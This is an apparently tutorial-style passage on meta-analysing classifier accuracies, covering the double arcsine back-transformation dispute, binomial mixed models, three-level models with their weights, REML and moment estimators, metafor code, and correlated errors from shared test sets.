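An analyst converts a pooled logit y back to an accuracy with e^y/(1 + e^y), and a pooled plain arcsine value y with sin²y. Neither result is exactly the average accuracy, because both transformations are nonlinear.

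The double arcsine has a more complicated inverse, which the statistician John Miller published in 1978:

p = ½{1 − sgn(cos 2y) × √(1 − [sin 2y + (sin 2y − 1/sin 2y)/n]²)}

Here sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The formula contains n because the same accuracy has a different double arcsine for every test-set size. For a single result, the analyst enters that result's n. With y = 1.2458 and n = 200, the formula returns exactly 0.900. But a pooled value comes from many test sets, so the analyst must choose one n for all of them. For the same y, the formula gives 0.917 with n = 20, 0.906 with n = 50 and 0.898 with n = 1,000.

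The formula is also unreliable near accuracies of 0 and 1. Jeong (2018), in *Domain of Inverse Double Arcsine Transformation*, derived the range of possible transformed values for a given n and found that the inverse is erratic outside that range. With 20 test cases, for example, a perfect score transforms to 1.461, the highest possible value. Miller's formula would convert a pooled value of 1.50 to an accuracy of 0.989, which is lower than the accuracy of 1 it gives for 1.461. Jeong recommends setting the accuracy to 1 when the pooled value is above the upper limit and to 0 when it is below the lower limit.

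### The dispute over the double arcsine

Miller suggested using the harmonic mean of the sample sizes for n, without giving a reason. The harmonic mean is the number of samples divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their sizes, and small samples lower it sharply. If 19 classifiers have test sets of 10,000 cases and one has a test set of 20, the harmonic mean is only 385.

*Meta-analysis of prevalence* (Barendregt, Doi and colleagues, 2013) proposed a replacement, the inverse of the pooled estimate's variance. On the original, unhalved scale, a single result has a variance of about 1/n, so its inverse variance is about n. The inverse variance of a pooled estimate therefore acts as an effective sample size. The same paper preferred the double arcsine to the logit for pooling proportions, and many meta-analysts adopted it. Lin and Xu searched Google Scholar in June 2020 and found that use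 of the double arcsine in meta-analyses had been growing for two decades.

Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues (2019), in *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman-Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta-analysis*, showed how badly the harmonic mean can fail. They pooled five studies of hepatitis C infection in Nepal, with samples of 29 to more than 200,000 people. The harmonic mean of the sample sizes was 85. The pooled double arcsine was 0.044, a sensible summary of the five transformed values, but converting it back using the harmonic mean gave a prevalence of exactly zero, with a confidence interval from zero to zero, even though every study had found infections.

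The zero arises because a sample of 85 people with no infections has a double arcsine of 0.054, and the pooled value is lower still. No proportion corresponds to it. Other choices of n gave very different answers:

| Sample size in the inverse | Infections per 1,000 people (random-effects model) |
|---|---|
| 85 (harmonic mean) | 0.00 |
| 500 | 1.10 |
| 1,254 (geometric mean) | 1.59 |
| 46,892 (arithmetic mean) | 1.96 |
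| 1,000,000 | 1.97 |

The plain arcsine gave 1.94 per 1,000. The logit did badly for a different reason. The normal approximation made two tiny studies with one infection each look too precise, which inflated the between-study variance and gave a random-effects estimate of 4.27 per 1,000, with an interval from 1.29 to 14.01. Schwarzer and colleagues advised special caution with the double arcsine and recommended a model that needs no transformation.

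The example also applies to classifiers if errors take the place of infections. Five classifiers with accuracies around 0.998 and test sets as uneven in size as the example's samples could produce a pooled accuracy of exactly 100%, even though all five made errors.

Doi and Xu (2021) defended the method in *The Freeman–Tukey double arcsine transformation for the meta-analysis of proportions*. They objected that its critics had not fully investigated other ways of converting back and seemed unaware of the 2013 inverse. After reanalysing the same five studies and adding a simulation, they still regarded the transformation as a valuable option. They also considered these studies a poor test case because they thought meta-analysis may be the wrong tool for estimating a country's burden of disease.

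The reply answers the objection about the harmonic mean, but Röver and Friede (2022), in *Double arcsine transform not appropriate for meta-analysis*, argued that the problem starts with the transform itself. The double arcsine puts proportions from samples of different sizes on different scales, so averaging them is questionable whichever inverse is used afterwards, and a better inverse might only hide the problem.

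Their main example uses two of the hepatitis studies. One found 32 infections among 16,557 people (0.00193) and the other found 1 among 676 (0.00148). The first proportion is higher, but its double arcsine is lower (0.0443 against 0.0464). Pooling the two and converting back with the 2013 inverse gives 0.00194, which is higher than both original proportions.

The same reversal can happen with classifiers. A classifier that gets 199 of 200 cases right is less accurate than one that gets 20 of 20 right, but its double arcsine effect size is higher (1.486 versus 1.461).

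In another example, Röver and Friede took four studies, each with an observed proportion of exactly 10%, and with sample sizes of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. With the harmonic mean of the sample sizes, 36, the confidence interval for the pooled proportion can exclude 10%. By symmetry, four classifiers, each with an accuracy of 0.90 on test sets of these sizes, would have a pooled accuracy of about 0.91 and an interval that excludes 0.90.

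### Which objections matter when test sets are large

As n grows, the double arcsine approaches the plain arcsine. Jeong found that the largest relative gap between them, at a perfect score, was 2.2% for n = 200, 1.4% for n = 500 and 1% for n = 1,013. These percentages refer to the transformed values, and the error in accuracy is much smaller. Converting a double arcsine back with sin²y gives a result within half a test case, or 1/(2n), of the observed accuracy. With 1,000 test cases, the difference is less than 0.05 percentage points.

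The reversals are therefore a problem mainly for small test sets. Röver and Friede, who describe them, accept that they may matter less when all samples are large, but add that the plain arcsine avoids them. Empirical comparisons have found no advantage of the double arcsine over the plain one in meta-analysis. With large test sets, the double arcsine does little harm, but it has no benefit that would justify its complicated inverse.

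The choice of back-transformation makes little difference in a collection like the satellite-image study's. Klingwort and colleagues report a pooled double arcsine of 1.2384 with a standard error of 0.0331. To convert it back, they used the inverse variance as n, which gives 1/0.0331² = 913 and an accuracy of 0.894. Strictly, this rule applies to the unhalved scale. Variances are four times smaller on their halved scale, so the matching n is a quarter of 913, or 228, and the accuracy is 0.895. The plain inverse, sin²y, gives 0.894. The confidence interval, from 0.85 to 0.93, is far wider than these differences.

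The harmonic mean is risky even if most test sets are large, because one small test set can lower it. Analysts who keep the double arcsine should try several values of n, as Schwarzer and colleagues advise.

Random-effects models also assume that true effect sizes follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, but both arcsine scales end at π/2. Lin and Xu consider the logit more suitable for this reason, since it can take any value. In the satellite-image study, the true effect sizes have an estimated standard deviation of √(0.0173 + 0.0099) = 0.165, and the pooled value is two standard deviations below π/2. The model therefore places about 2% of true results beyond a perfect score. Larger test sets cannot fix this, because they reduce sampling error but not the spread of true accuracies.

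Arcsine values are also hard to interpret because a difference between them has no everyday meaning, whereas a logit difference translates directly into odds. For example, Loconte and colleagues estimate a coefficient of −0.38 for testing a deception classifier on a different dataset instead of by cross-validation. Since e^−0.38 is 0.68, the odds of a correct answer are about a third lower. Meta-analysts who pool the area under the ROC curve also use the logit.

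### How the three syntheses chose their scale

The satellite-image and Twitter sentiment studies both used the double arcsine, and both justified it partly with the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how far a set of values departs from a normal distribution. In each study, accuracies transformed with the double arcsine were closer to normal by this test than those transformed with the logit, the logarithm or the plain arcsine. Klingwort and colleagues also cite Doi and Xu's reply as grounds for preferring the transformation "after some controversy", although Röver and Friede had answered that reply in 2022.

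Rohde and colleagues also argue that some accuracies in their collection are close to 1, where the logit has an unstable variance. They cite Schwarzer and colleagues, among others, who criticise the logit but recommend a binomial model instead of the double arcsine. Making v more stable would also barely change the weights in Rohde and colleagues' data, because v is a tiny part of the total variance and nearly all the rest comes from differences in true accuracy.

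The deception-detection study used the logit, and Loconte and colleagues did not base this choice on a normality test.

The Shapiro–Wilk test is a weak basis for choosing a scale because it checks whether the observed effect sizes together follow one normal distribution, which the three-level model does not assume. The model assumes that sampling errors, deviations of results within their study, and deviations of studies from the overall average are each normally distributed. Observed values can look far from normal even when these assumptions hold, for instance if one paper with an unusually high average contributes many of the results, as in the satellite-image study. They can also form clusters because some papers have two categories and others thirteen, in which case the remedy is to add the number of categories as a moderator.

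The Shapiro–Wilk test also assumes independent values, but results from the same paper are not independent. The double arcsine's better result than the plain arcsine's is particularly hard to interpret, because the two transformations are almost identical for large test sets.

A better check is to fit the model first and then examine the estimated deviations of studies and results, preferably in a plot, since 20 studies are too few for a formal test to detect much. Repeating the analysis on another scale also helps. If the logit and the plain arcsine give similar pooled accuracies, the choice between them matters little. If they don't, the result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and the analyst should report both figures.

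### The binomial mixed model

Analysts can also skip the transformation of observed accuracies and model the counts directly. For each result, the number of correct answers k follows a binomial distribution with n cases and a true accuracy p. The model then describes the true accuracies on the logit scale:

log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + study deviation + result deviation

Here μ is the overall average, and the two deviations are random effects with variances σ²_B and σ²_W. This is a generalized linear mixed model with a binomial distribution, also called a mixed-effects logistic regression. It still uses the logit, but applies it to the unknown true accuracy, which can be very close to 1 without equalling it. An observed accuracy of exactly 1 therefore needs no added 0.5. The analyst also does not have to calculate v, which removes the correlation between effect sizes and their estimated variances.

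In the hepatitis example, this model gave 1.95 infections per 1,000 people, with an interval from 1.78 to 2.14. It estimated the between-study variance as zero, whereas the ordinary logit analysis of the same five studies gave a large estimate. The two methods differ most when some results have only a few errors. With hundreds of errors per result, the normal approximation is good, and the methods should give nearly the same answer.

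Schwarzer and colleagues describe a version with one random effect per study, which is enough if each study contributes one proportion. For classifier papers, the model also needs the result deviation. Without it, the model gives all classifiers in a paper the same true accuracy, and with large test sets its estimate of the uncertainty in each paper's average will be far too low.

An inflated n, such as a count of pixels, is also harder to correct in the binomial model. In an ordinary meta-analysis, the analyst can replace v with a larger, more realistic value, but the binomial model has no v, so the analyst would have to scale k and n down to match an effective number of cases.

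Schwarzer and colleagues see only one disadvantage, that the software does not report each study's weight. They consider this minor and suggest the plain arcsine to anyone who disagrees. The weights are useful for classifier papers because a few papers often supply many of the results, but an analyst can learn much the same by leaving out one paper at a time and refitting the model. Forest plots still need a confidence interval calculated separately for each result. Lin and Xu recommend the arcsine transformations for calculating these intervals, though not for the pooling itself.

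With fewer than about ten studies or ten events, the fitting algorithm may fail to converge. Lin and Xu report that Bayesian versions of the model, which combine the data with prior assumptions about the average and the heterogeneity, can also fail to converge. An ordinary analysis of transformed accuracies may still produce an estimate then, but they warn that it could be heavily biased.

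## The three-level model and its weights

After extraction and transformation, each row of the table holds an effect size y, a sampling variance v, and labels for its study and its result. The three-level model describes how these rows arise and so determines each paper's weight, including how much more a paper with 27 accuracies should count than a paper with one.

### The model, level by level

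Let y_ij be the effect size of result i in study j. The model has one equation for each level:

Level 1: y_ij = θ_ij + e_ij

Level 2: θ_ij = κ_j + w_ij

Level 3: κ_j = μ + u_j

At level 1, θ_ij is the true effect size, the value the classifier would reach on an unlimited supply of similar test cases. The sampling error e_ij has variance v_ij. At level 2, κ_j is the average of the true effect sizes that study j could have produced, and w_ij is the deviation of one particular classifier from it, with variance σ²_W. At level 3, μ is the overall average and u_j is the deviation of study j, with variance σ²_B. Substituting each equation into the one above it gives

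y_ij = μ + u_j + w_ij + e_ij

An invented result shows how the terms add up on the scale of the satellite-image study, where the overall average is 1.238, or an accuracy of 0.89. Suppose a paper works with blurry images, so that its study effect is −0.120 and its average is 1.118, or 0.81. One of its classifiers is better than the others, with a result effect of +0.080, so its true value is 1.198, or 0.87. The test set happens to be slightly hard, with a sampling error of −0.010, so the paper reports 1.188, or 0.86. A meta-analyst sees only the last number, but can estimate the variances of the separate terms from several papers with several results each.

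### What the model assumes

The model assumes that u, w and e are normally distributed with mean zero and are independent, both within and between levels. Van den Noortgate, López-López and colleagues (2014), in *Meta-analysis of multiple outcomes*, call this independence crucial. It means, for example, that a paper's unusually high accuracies give no information about how much its classifiers differ from each other. The assumption is doubtful near the top of the scale, because a paper with an average accuracy of 0.99 has little room for such differences.

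The model also assumes that σ²_W is the same in every study, which Klingwort and colleagues describe as common practice. This assumption fits classifier papers poorly, because one team may try five settings of the same neural network while another compares a neural network with a decision tree, and the second team's accuracies will usually differ more. Kulinskaya and Hoaglin (2026), in *Simulations for estimation of random effects and overall effect in three-level meta-analysis*, point out that each study could have its own variance, but the analyst would then have to estimate it from that study alone, which is impossible for the six satellite papers with a single result.

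The sampling errors of two results are independent in the model even if both come from the same paper, which is wrong when classifiers share test cases (covered in the next section). The model also gives every pair of results from the same paper the same covariance, so two versions of one algorithm are modelled as no more alike than two unrelated algorithms. Van den Noortgate and colleagues tested the effect of such simplifications by simulating studies that varied in size, number of results and correlation between results. The average, its standard error and its confidence interval were still sound in a variety of realistic situations.

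Finally, the model treats v as known, so it does not correct for a mistake in n, such as counting pixels instead of images.

### The covariance matrix of one study's results

Two results from the same study have the study effect u_j in common and nothing else. Their covariance is therefore the variance of u_j, which is σ²_B. The variance of a single result is the sum of all three components, σ²_B + σ²_W + v_ij. For a study with three results, these values form the following matrix:

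| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result 1 | σ²_B + σ²_W + v₁ | σ²_B | σ²_B |
| Result 2 | σ²_B | σ²_B + σ²_W + v₂ | σ²_B |
| Result 3 | σ²_B | σ²_B | σ²_B + σ²_W + v₃ |

Results from different studies have zero covariance, so the covariance matrix for a whole collection has one block per study and zeros everywhere else. In the satellite-image meta-analysis, the matrix has 86 rows and 20 blocks.

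Klingwort and colleagues estimate σ²_B as 0.0173 and σ²_W as 0.0099, and the sampling variances in their data are negligible. The covariance matrix for one paper's effect sizes therefore has 0.0272 on the diagonal and 0.0173 elsewhere. The intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between two true effect sizes from the same paper, is 0.0173/0.0272 = 0.64.

### From covariances to weights

The pooled estimate is a weighted mean, but results from the same paper partly repeat each other, so 1/variance is no longer the right weight for each result. In general, the weights come from inverting the covariance matrix. Each result's weight is the sum of its row in the inverted matrix, and the variance of the pooled estimate is 1 divided by the sum of all the entries in that matrix.

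A satellite paper with two results gets less weight than it would if the results were independent. Independent results would each have a weight of 1/0.0272 = 36.8, for a total of 73.5. The covariance matrix of the two results has 0.0272 on the diagonal and 0.0173 elsewhere. Its inverse has 61.7 on the diagonal and −39.3 elsewhere, so each row sums to 22.5 and the paper's weight is 44.9. The negative entries keep the information that the two results share from being counted twice.

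There is a simpler route to the same number. Take a study with m results and negligible sampling variance. Its average is

ȳ_j = μ + u_j + (w_1j + … + w_mj)/m

The study effect u_j is the same in all m results, so averaging doesn't reduce its variance, σ²_B. The m result effects are independent, so the variance of their average is σ²_W/m. The weight of the study is the inverse of the sum:

W_j = 1/(σ²_B + σ²_W/m)

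For m = 2 this gives 1/(0.0173 + 0.00495) = 44.9, as before. The pooled estimate is the sum of W_j × ȳ_j over all studies, divided by the sum of the W_j.

At one extreme, where papers do not differ from each other (σ²_B = 0), the formula gives a paper the weight m/σ²_W, so a paper with 27 results counts 27 times as much as a paper with one. At the other, where the results within a paper do not differ (σ²_W = 0), every paper has the same weight. *Three-level meta-analysis of dependent effect sizes* explains that a study with 20 results does not contribute 20 times as much as a study with one, and that its exact weight depends on how strongly its results depend on each other.

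When sampling variance is too large to ignore, results from bigger test sets get more weight within their paper. Each result's weight within its paper is proportional to 1/(σ²_W + v_ij). If S_j is the sum of these values over the paper's results, the paper's total weight is 1/(σ²_B + 1/S_j).

### Estimating the variances with REML

The weights depend on σ²_B and σ²_W, which the analyst has to estimate from the same data, usually by restricted maximum likelihood (REML).

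Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the values of μ, σ²_B and σ²_W that make the observed effect sizes most probable. Its variance estimates tend to be too small because the estimated average is always closer to the data than the true average is. For the same reason, dividing the sum of squared deviations by n underestimates the variance in a simple sample, and dividing by n − 1 corrects this. REML makes the corresponding correction for more complicated models by using only differences between effect sizes, which do not depend on μ. With 20 equally precise study averages, the correction raises their estimated variance by about 5%.

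No formula gives the REML estimates, so the software starts with a guess for the two variances, calculates how probable the differences are, adjusts the variances and repeats until it finds no further improvement. Van den Noortgate and colleagues note that the resulting likelihoods cannot be used to compare models with different moderators. That comparison requires ordinary maximum likelihood.

Differences between results of the same paper determine σ²_W, so papers with one result contribute nothing to it. The satellite-image study has 86 results from 20 papers, which give 86 − 20 = 66 independent differences, and 26 of these (39%) come from the paper by Nazir and colleagues. The spread of only 20 paper averages determines σ²_B.

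### The satellite-image study without moderators

Klingwort and colleagues collected papers on classifiers trained to recognise things relevant to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, especially those on cities, hunger and life on land. Nazir and colleagues looked for brick kilns in South Asia. Others mapped mangroves, oil palm plantations, fish ponds or solar power stations. The tasks had 2 to 13 categories, and every team split its labelled data at random into training and test sets.

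Earlier reviews in this field had often averaged accuracies without weights. Klingwort and colleagues present the use of sample sizes as an advantage of their approach, but a test set would have to shrink to about 25 cases before its sampling variance matched σ²_W. The weights therefore depend almost entirely on the number of results per paper:

| Results in the paper | Papers | Variance of the paper's average | Weight per paper | Share of total weight per paper |
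|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 | 0.0177 | 56.6 | 6.2% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.0187 | 53.4 | 5.8% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.0190 | 52.8 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0198 | 50.6 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0206 | 48.5 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.0223 | 44.9 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.0272 | 36.8 | 4.0% |

The paper with 27 results has 1.5 times the weight of a paper with one. Even an unlimited number of results would give it only 1.57 times as much, since σ²_B stays in the denominator.

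The weights of the 20 papers add up to 915, so the standard error of the pooled estimate is 1/√915 = 0.033, which matches the published value. If all 86 results were independent and had the same total variance, the standard error would be √(0.0272/86) = 0.018. More results from the same papers would improve precision only slightly. Even with unlimited results from each of the 20 papers, the standard error would be √(0.0173/20) = 0.029. Adding 20 papers with one accuracy each would reduce the standard error from 0.033 to 0.025.

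Without moderators, the three-level model of Klingwort and colleagues estimates an average accuracy of 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 0.93. Their abstract instead reports 0.90 (0.86 to 0.92), which comes from a model that includes the majority-class share. The forest plot for the model without moderators shows each paper's average accuracy in its own row, so readers can try other weights. Giving each of the 86 results the same weight raises the pooled accuracy to about 0.93, with an interval of roughly 0.91 to 0.95 if the results are treated as independent. Most of the increase comes from the 27 accuracies in the brick-kiln paper, which average 0.99.

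The plain average of the 20 study averages, converted back to an accuracy, is 0.89 with an interval of 0.85 to 0.93, the same as the three-level model's result. In this collection, the model is therefore useful mainly for estimating the two variances. Using it would matter more for the pooled accuracy if σ²_W were larger than σ²_B, because the weights would then depend more on the number of results per paper.

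Klingwort and colleagues also repeated part of their analysis without the brick-kiln paper to check whether they would still select the same moderators. The majority-class share remained in the best model, though under one of their two main criteria, the best model also included image resolution. They did not publish a pooled accuracy for the remaining 19 papers, but it comes to about 0.88 using the published study averages and unchanged variances.

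The widths of the intervals for single papers in the forest plot match 1.96 × √(σ²_B + σ²_W/m), so the intervals include the variation between papers. They indicate how far a paper with m results may fall from the overall average, not how precisely it measured its own kind of classifier. For example, the paper with the lowest average accuracy, 0.69, has seven results and an interval from 0.43 to 0.90. Without σ²_B, that interval would be about 0.62 to 0.76. Klingwort and colleagues note that the intervals of all 20 papers contain the pooled estimate, but about 19 in 20 such intervals should do so whenever the model is right, however much the papers differ.

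### Fitting the model in metafor

In the R package metafor, the function `escalc` calculates y and v, and `rma.mv` fits the model. For a table `dat` with the columns `study`, `result`, `k` and `n`, the code is:

```r
library(metafor)

dat <- escalc(measure = "PFT", xi = k, ni = n, data = dat)

res <- rma.mv(yi, vi, random = ~ 1 | study/result,
              data = dat, test = "t", dfs = "contain")

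summary(res)
profile(res)
predict(res, transf = transf.iarcsin)
```

`PFT` is the double arcsine transformation. `PAS` would give the plain arcsine, and `PLO` would give the logit, which needs `transf.ilogit` in the last line. The term `~ 1 | study/result` adds one random effect for each study and another for each result within a study. Using `~ 1 | study` instead would leave out the result-level effect, a common mistake whose consequences are described in the next section. REML is the default method, so the call doesn't set it.

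The output labels the variance components `sigma^2.1` and `sigma^2.2`, in the order of the random effects in the call. With `study/result`, the first is σ²_B. Assink and Wibbelink list the result identifier first in their tutorial, so their first component is σ²_W. Anyone who adapts their code should check the column that names the factor to see which component is which.

The `profile` command checks whether the data can separate the two variances. It fixes one of them at a series of values, refits the model each time and plots the likelihood. The metafor Package demonstrates this on a dataset about school calendars, with 56 studies from 11 school districts. In the three-level model, each curve peaks clearly at its estimate. Adding superfluous random effects makes large parts of the curves flat, although the ordinary output still looks normal and the average is the same.

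The third level can change the average as well as its standard error. In the school data, treating the 56 studies as independent gives an average difference in achievement of 0.128 with a standard error of 0.044. Adding the district level changes these to 0.185 and 0.085.

Other software can fit the same model. Van den Noortgate and colleagues used the commercial program SAS, and *Meta-analysis with the glmmTMB R package* (2026) describes how to fit the model in glmmTMB, a general R package for models with random effects.

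### Estimation with few studies

Klingwort and colleagues cite two publications to support pooling only 20 papers. Hedges, Tipton and Johnson (2010) introduced robust variance estimation rather than a three-level model, and Polanin and Pigott wrote about significance testing in meta-analysis. Neither publication is the most direct evidence on how well a three-level model estimates its variances.

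*Three-level meta-analysis of dependent effect sizes* tested the three-level model, but only with 30 or 60 studies, because researchers often treat 30 groups as the minimum for multilevel models. In almost all of the 432 combinations of conditions, about 90% of the model's 90% confidence intervals contained the true average, as they should. When the analysis ignored the dependence between five strongly correlated results per study, typically only 65% to 75% of the intervals did. According to the paper, collections with fewer than 30 studies may produce standard errors that are too small and, above all, a biased σ²_B.

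Even an unbiased estimate of σ²_B is imprecise with 20 papers. The averages in the satellite-image study have a variance of about 0.019 on the transformed scale. If we treat them as 20 equally precise draws from a normal distribution, the data are compatible with values of σ²_B from roughly 0.006 to 0.035. The pooled accuracy stays at 0.89 or 0.90 over this range, but the standard error would be 0.022 at the lower end and 0.045 at the upper end, so the width of the published confidence interval is uncertain.

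Kulinskaya and Hoaglin simulated smaller collections, the equivalent of 5 to 50 classifier papers with 2 to 20 results each, and fitted the model with `rma.mv`. Their effect sizes were standardised differences between two groups of people, so the exact figures may not carry over to accuracies.

The clearest problem they found was with confidence intervals. By default, `rma.mv` multiplies the standard error by 1.96, the value from the normal distribution. With five papers, the resulting 95% intervals often contained the true average less than 90% of the time. Using a t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of papers minus one brought coverage close to 95%. The authors want meta-analysis software to display a forceful warning if it does not use t-based intervals by default.

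The degrees of freedom matter as much as the choice of distribution. The option `tdist = TRUE`, which Assink and Wibbelink recommend, bases them on the number of results. For five papers with ten results each, this gives 49 degrees of freedom and multiplies the standard error by 2.01, barely more than the normal distribution's 1.96. The setting `dfs = "contain"` in the code above uses the number of papers instead, which gives four degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.78. Klingwort and colleagues also used the number of papers for their pooled estimate, with 19 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.09.

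REML also underestimated both variances in many of the simulations. The bias was worst with 20 participants per result. For example, with five papers and two results each, REML underestimated a true σ²_W of 0.5 by about 0.1. The bias was negligible with at least 100 participants per result and at least five results per paper. Most classifier test sets have more than 100 examples, so the bias should be small for them, but many papers report fewer than five results.

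`rma.mv` found no solution in 7% to 11% of the simulated datasets when the true variances were close to zero, and in up to 45% for the largest collections with the smallest samples. Failures became negligible as the variances grew. Accuracies from different papers usually vary widely, so convergence should rarely be a problem in a simple model like the satellite-image study's. Kulinskaya and Hoaglin used only metafor's default search algorithm, and an analyst who gets an error can try another algorithm.

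A three-level model is harder to fit when it has a separate study effect for each type of outcome. In a synthesis of classifiers, a similar model would estimate a separate σ²_B for neural networks, decision trees and other algorithms. *Estimating Outcome-Specific Effects in Meta-Analyses of Multiple Outcomes* (Fernández-Castilla, Aloe and colleagues, 2020) summarises a simulation by Park and Beretvas in which such a model sometimes failed to converge, especially with 20 studies, a small between-study variance and unequal numbers of results. With 50 studies, it did as well as robust variance estimation. Fernández-Castilla and colleagues also found that applying a robust correction to the standard errors after fitting gave correct 95% confidence intervals, even when the model had the wrong structure.

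### Moment estimators as an alternative

Kulinskaya and Hoaglin propose replacing REML with a method that needs no search. It resembles analysis of variance, which splits variation into parts within and between groups. The analyst fixes the weights in advance, squares each result's deviation from its own paper's average, and takes the weighted sum. The expected value of this sum depends only on σ²_W and the known sampling variances, so setting the observed sum equal to its expected value gives an estimate of σ²_W. A second sum, which uses the deviations of the paper averages from the overall average, gives an estimate of σ²_B in the same way. The analyst sets any negative estimate to zero.

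The satellite-image study illustrates the second step, with equal weights for all papers and the published σ²_W of 0.0099. The expected variance of the paper averages is σ²_B plus σ²_W times the mean of 1/m, and that mean is 0.51 for these 20 papers. The observed variance is 0.0188, so σ²_B is 0.0188 − 0.51 × 0.0099, or about 0.014. REML gave 0.0173, which is reasonably close given how imprecise an estimate of this variance from 20 papers is.

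In the simulations, the new estimators always converged and were often less biased than REML, although they somewhat overestimated σ²_B in the smallest collections. Kulinskaya and Hoaglin recommend them for general use and published R programs for them.

Kulinskaya and Hoaglin weight each result by its effective sample size. This is sensible when studies have between 20 and 1,000 participants, but test sets for remote sensing classifiers can range from a few hundred images to millions of pixels, so a paper that counts pixels would determine the pooled accuracy almost alone. The method works with any fixed weights, so an analyst could weight all papers equally, and all results within each paper equally. Kulinskaya and Hoaglin did not test that version, so their simulation results may not apply to it.

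## Results that share test cases or datasets

The three-level model assumes that results have independent sampling errors, but most papers test all their classifiers on the same cases, so those errors are correlated. The study effect accounts for similarity between the classifiers' true accuracies, but not for this correlation.

### The covariance of two accuracies from one test set

Suppose a paper tests two classifiers on the same 200 tweets. The first gets 170 right, an accuracy of 0.85, and the second gets 160 right, an accuracy of 0.80. Their joint results are:

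| | Second classifier right | Second classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier right | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| First classifier wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Let X be 1 if the first classifier gets a tweet right and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the same for the second. The covariance of X and Y is the expected value of XY minus the product of their separate expected values. XY equals 1 only when both classifiers are right, so the covariance for one tweet is p₁₂ − p₁p₂, where p₁₂ is the share of cases that both get right. Each accuracy is an average over n tweets. Different tweets are independent, so only the n pairs of X and Y from the same tweet contribute, and averaging divides their sum by n². The covariance of the two accuracies is therefore

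n(p₁₂ − p₁p₂)/n² = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂)/n

Two classifiers tested on the same 200 tweets have accuracies of 0.85 and 0.80, and both are right on 0.75 of the tweets. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The difference is 0.07, so the covariance between the two accuracy estimates is 0.07/200 = 0.00035. Dividing this by the product of the two standard errors gives a correlation of 0.07/√(0.85 × 0.15 × 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.49. The test-set size cancels, so the same proportions on 20,000 tweets would give the same correlation.

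The correlation increases the standard error of the two accuracies' average and reduces that of their difference. The average has a standard error of 0.023, whereas the formula for independent results gives 0.019. The difference has a standard error of 0.027 instead of 0.038, because a hard test set lowers both accuracies and this shared effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. An analyst who ignores the correlation will be overconfident about the general level of accuracy and too cautious about which classifier is better.

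The correlation between two accuracies stays approximately the same on the logit or arcsine scale. The covariance of the transformed accuracies is then ρ√(v₁v₂), where ρ is the correlation and v₁ and v₂ are their sampling variances on that scale.

Papers seldom report p₁₂, the proportion of cases that both classifiers get right. Each classifier's confusion matrix gives only its own accuracy, p₁ or p₂. A coder can recover p₁₂ if the paper publishes its predictions case by case, or if it compares the two classifiers with McNemar's test and reports the number of cases that only one of them got right. In the example, the first classifier was right and the second wrong on 20 of the 200 tweets, so p₁₂ = 0.85 − 20/200 = 0.75.

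The accuracies alone limit the correlation. With accuracies of 0.85 and 0.80, both classifiers are right on between 65% and 80% of the tweets, so the correlation must lie between −0.21 and 0.84. The upper limit is lower when the accuracies are far apart. For accuracies of 0.95 and 0.70 it is 0.35, because the weaker classifier makes many errors that the stronger one cannot share.

### How the study effect absorbs the correlation

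If all results have the same sampling variance v and the sampling errors of any two results from one paper have correlation ρ, the covariance of those two results is σ²_B + ρv. In the three-level model, this covariance is σ²_B alone, so fitting the model overestimates the between-study variance by ρv and underestimates the within-study variance by the same amount. The total variance and the covariance are still correct, so the pooled accuracy and its standard error are too.

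The error in the split is usually small for classifiers. If each paper in the satellite-image study had used only 100 test cases, v would be 0.0025. A correlation of 0.49 would then raise the estimate of σ²_B from 0.0173 to about 0.0185 and lower that of σ²_W from 0.0099 to about 0.0087.

The compensation fails if σ²_W is smaller than ρv, because the estimate of σ²_W cannot fall below zero. It is also incomplete if test sets vary greatly in size, or if only some papers test their classifiers on the same cases, because a single σ²_B cannot adjust by a different amount for each paper. Correlated sampling errors therefore matter mainly in collections with small test sets and classifiers of similar true accuracy.

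This mechanism explains why the simulation in *Three-level meta-analysis of dependent effect sizes* produced unbiased estimates and standard errors, even though the results within each study came from the same sample.

In *Methods for dealing with multiple outcomes in meta-analysis*, Moeyaert, Ugille and colleagues simulated studies that measured several outcomes on the same people, under 216 sets of conditions. They compared the three-level model with averaging each study's results and with robust variance estimation. All three methods estimated the overall average without bias. The three-level model slightly underestimated the variance of true effects with 25 studies, while averaging underestimated it severely. Averaging also overestimated the standard error by 36% when each study had four outcomes with uncorrelated errors. The usual averaging method gives a study's average the same sampling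 variance as a single result, which is right only if the results are perfectly correlated.

*Addressing Dependency in Meta-Analysis* (Assink and Wibbelink, 2024) reports objections to relying on these simulations alone, raised by Wolfgang Viechtbauer, who wrote metafor. The simulated models had no moderators, whereas most real meta-analyses test many. The three-level model also assumes that all outcomes vary equally across studies. If they don't, its confidence intervals can be too narrow for the more variable outcomes and too wide for the others. Viechtbauer and others therefore prefer to model the sampling correlation explicitly.

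### Assuming a correlation

An analyst who doesn't know ρ can assume a value and enter the resulting covariances in the model. In metafor, the function `vcalc` builds the matrix:

```r
dat$id <- 1:nrow(dat)

V <- vcalc(vi, cluster = testset, obs = id, rho = 0.5, data = dat)

res <- rma.mv(yi, V, random = ~ 1 | study/id,
              data = dat, test = "t", dfs = "contain")
```

Each test set needs its own label in the `testset` column so that `vcalc` correlates only results that share cases. The matrix `V` replaces the column of sampling variances, and the random effects stay the same.

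Assink and Wibbelink applied this approach to 100 effect sizes from 17 studies on reoffending among young offenders with and without a mental disorder. The effect size was the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. Many came from the same participants, for example because a study counted both rearrests and returns to prison. The assumed correlation changed the pooled difference noticeably:

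| Assumed correlation of sampling errors | Pooled difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary three-level model) | 0.427 | 0.118 |
| 0.40 | 0.385 | 0.102 |
| 0.60 | 0.368 | 0.097 |
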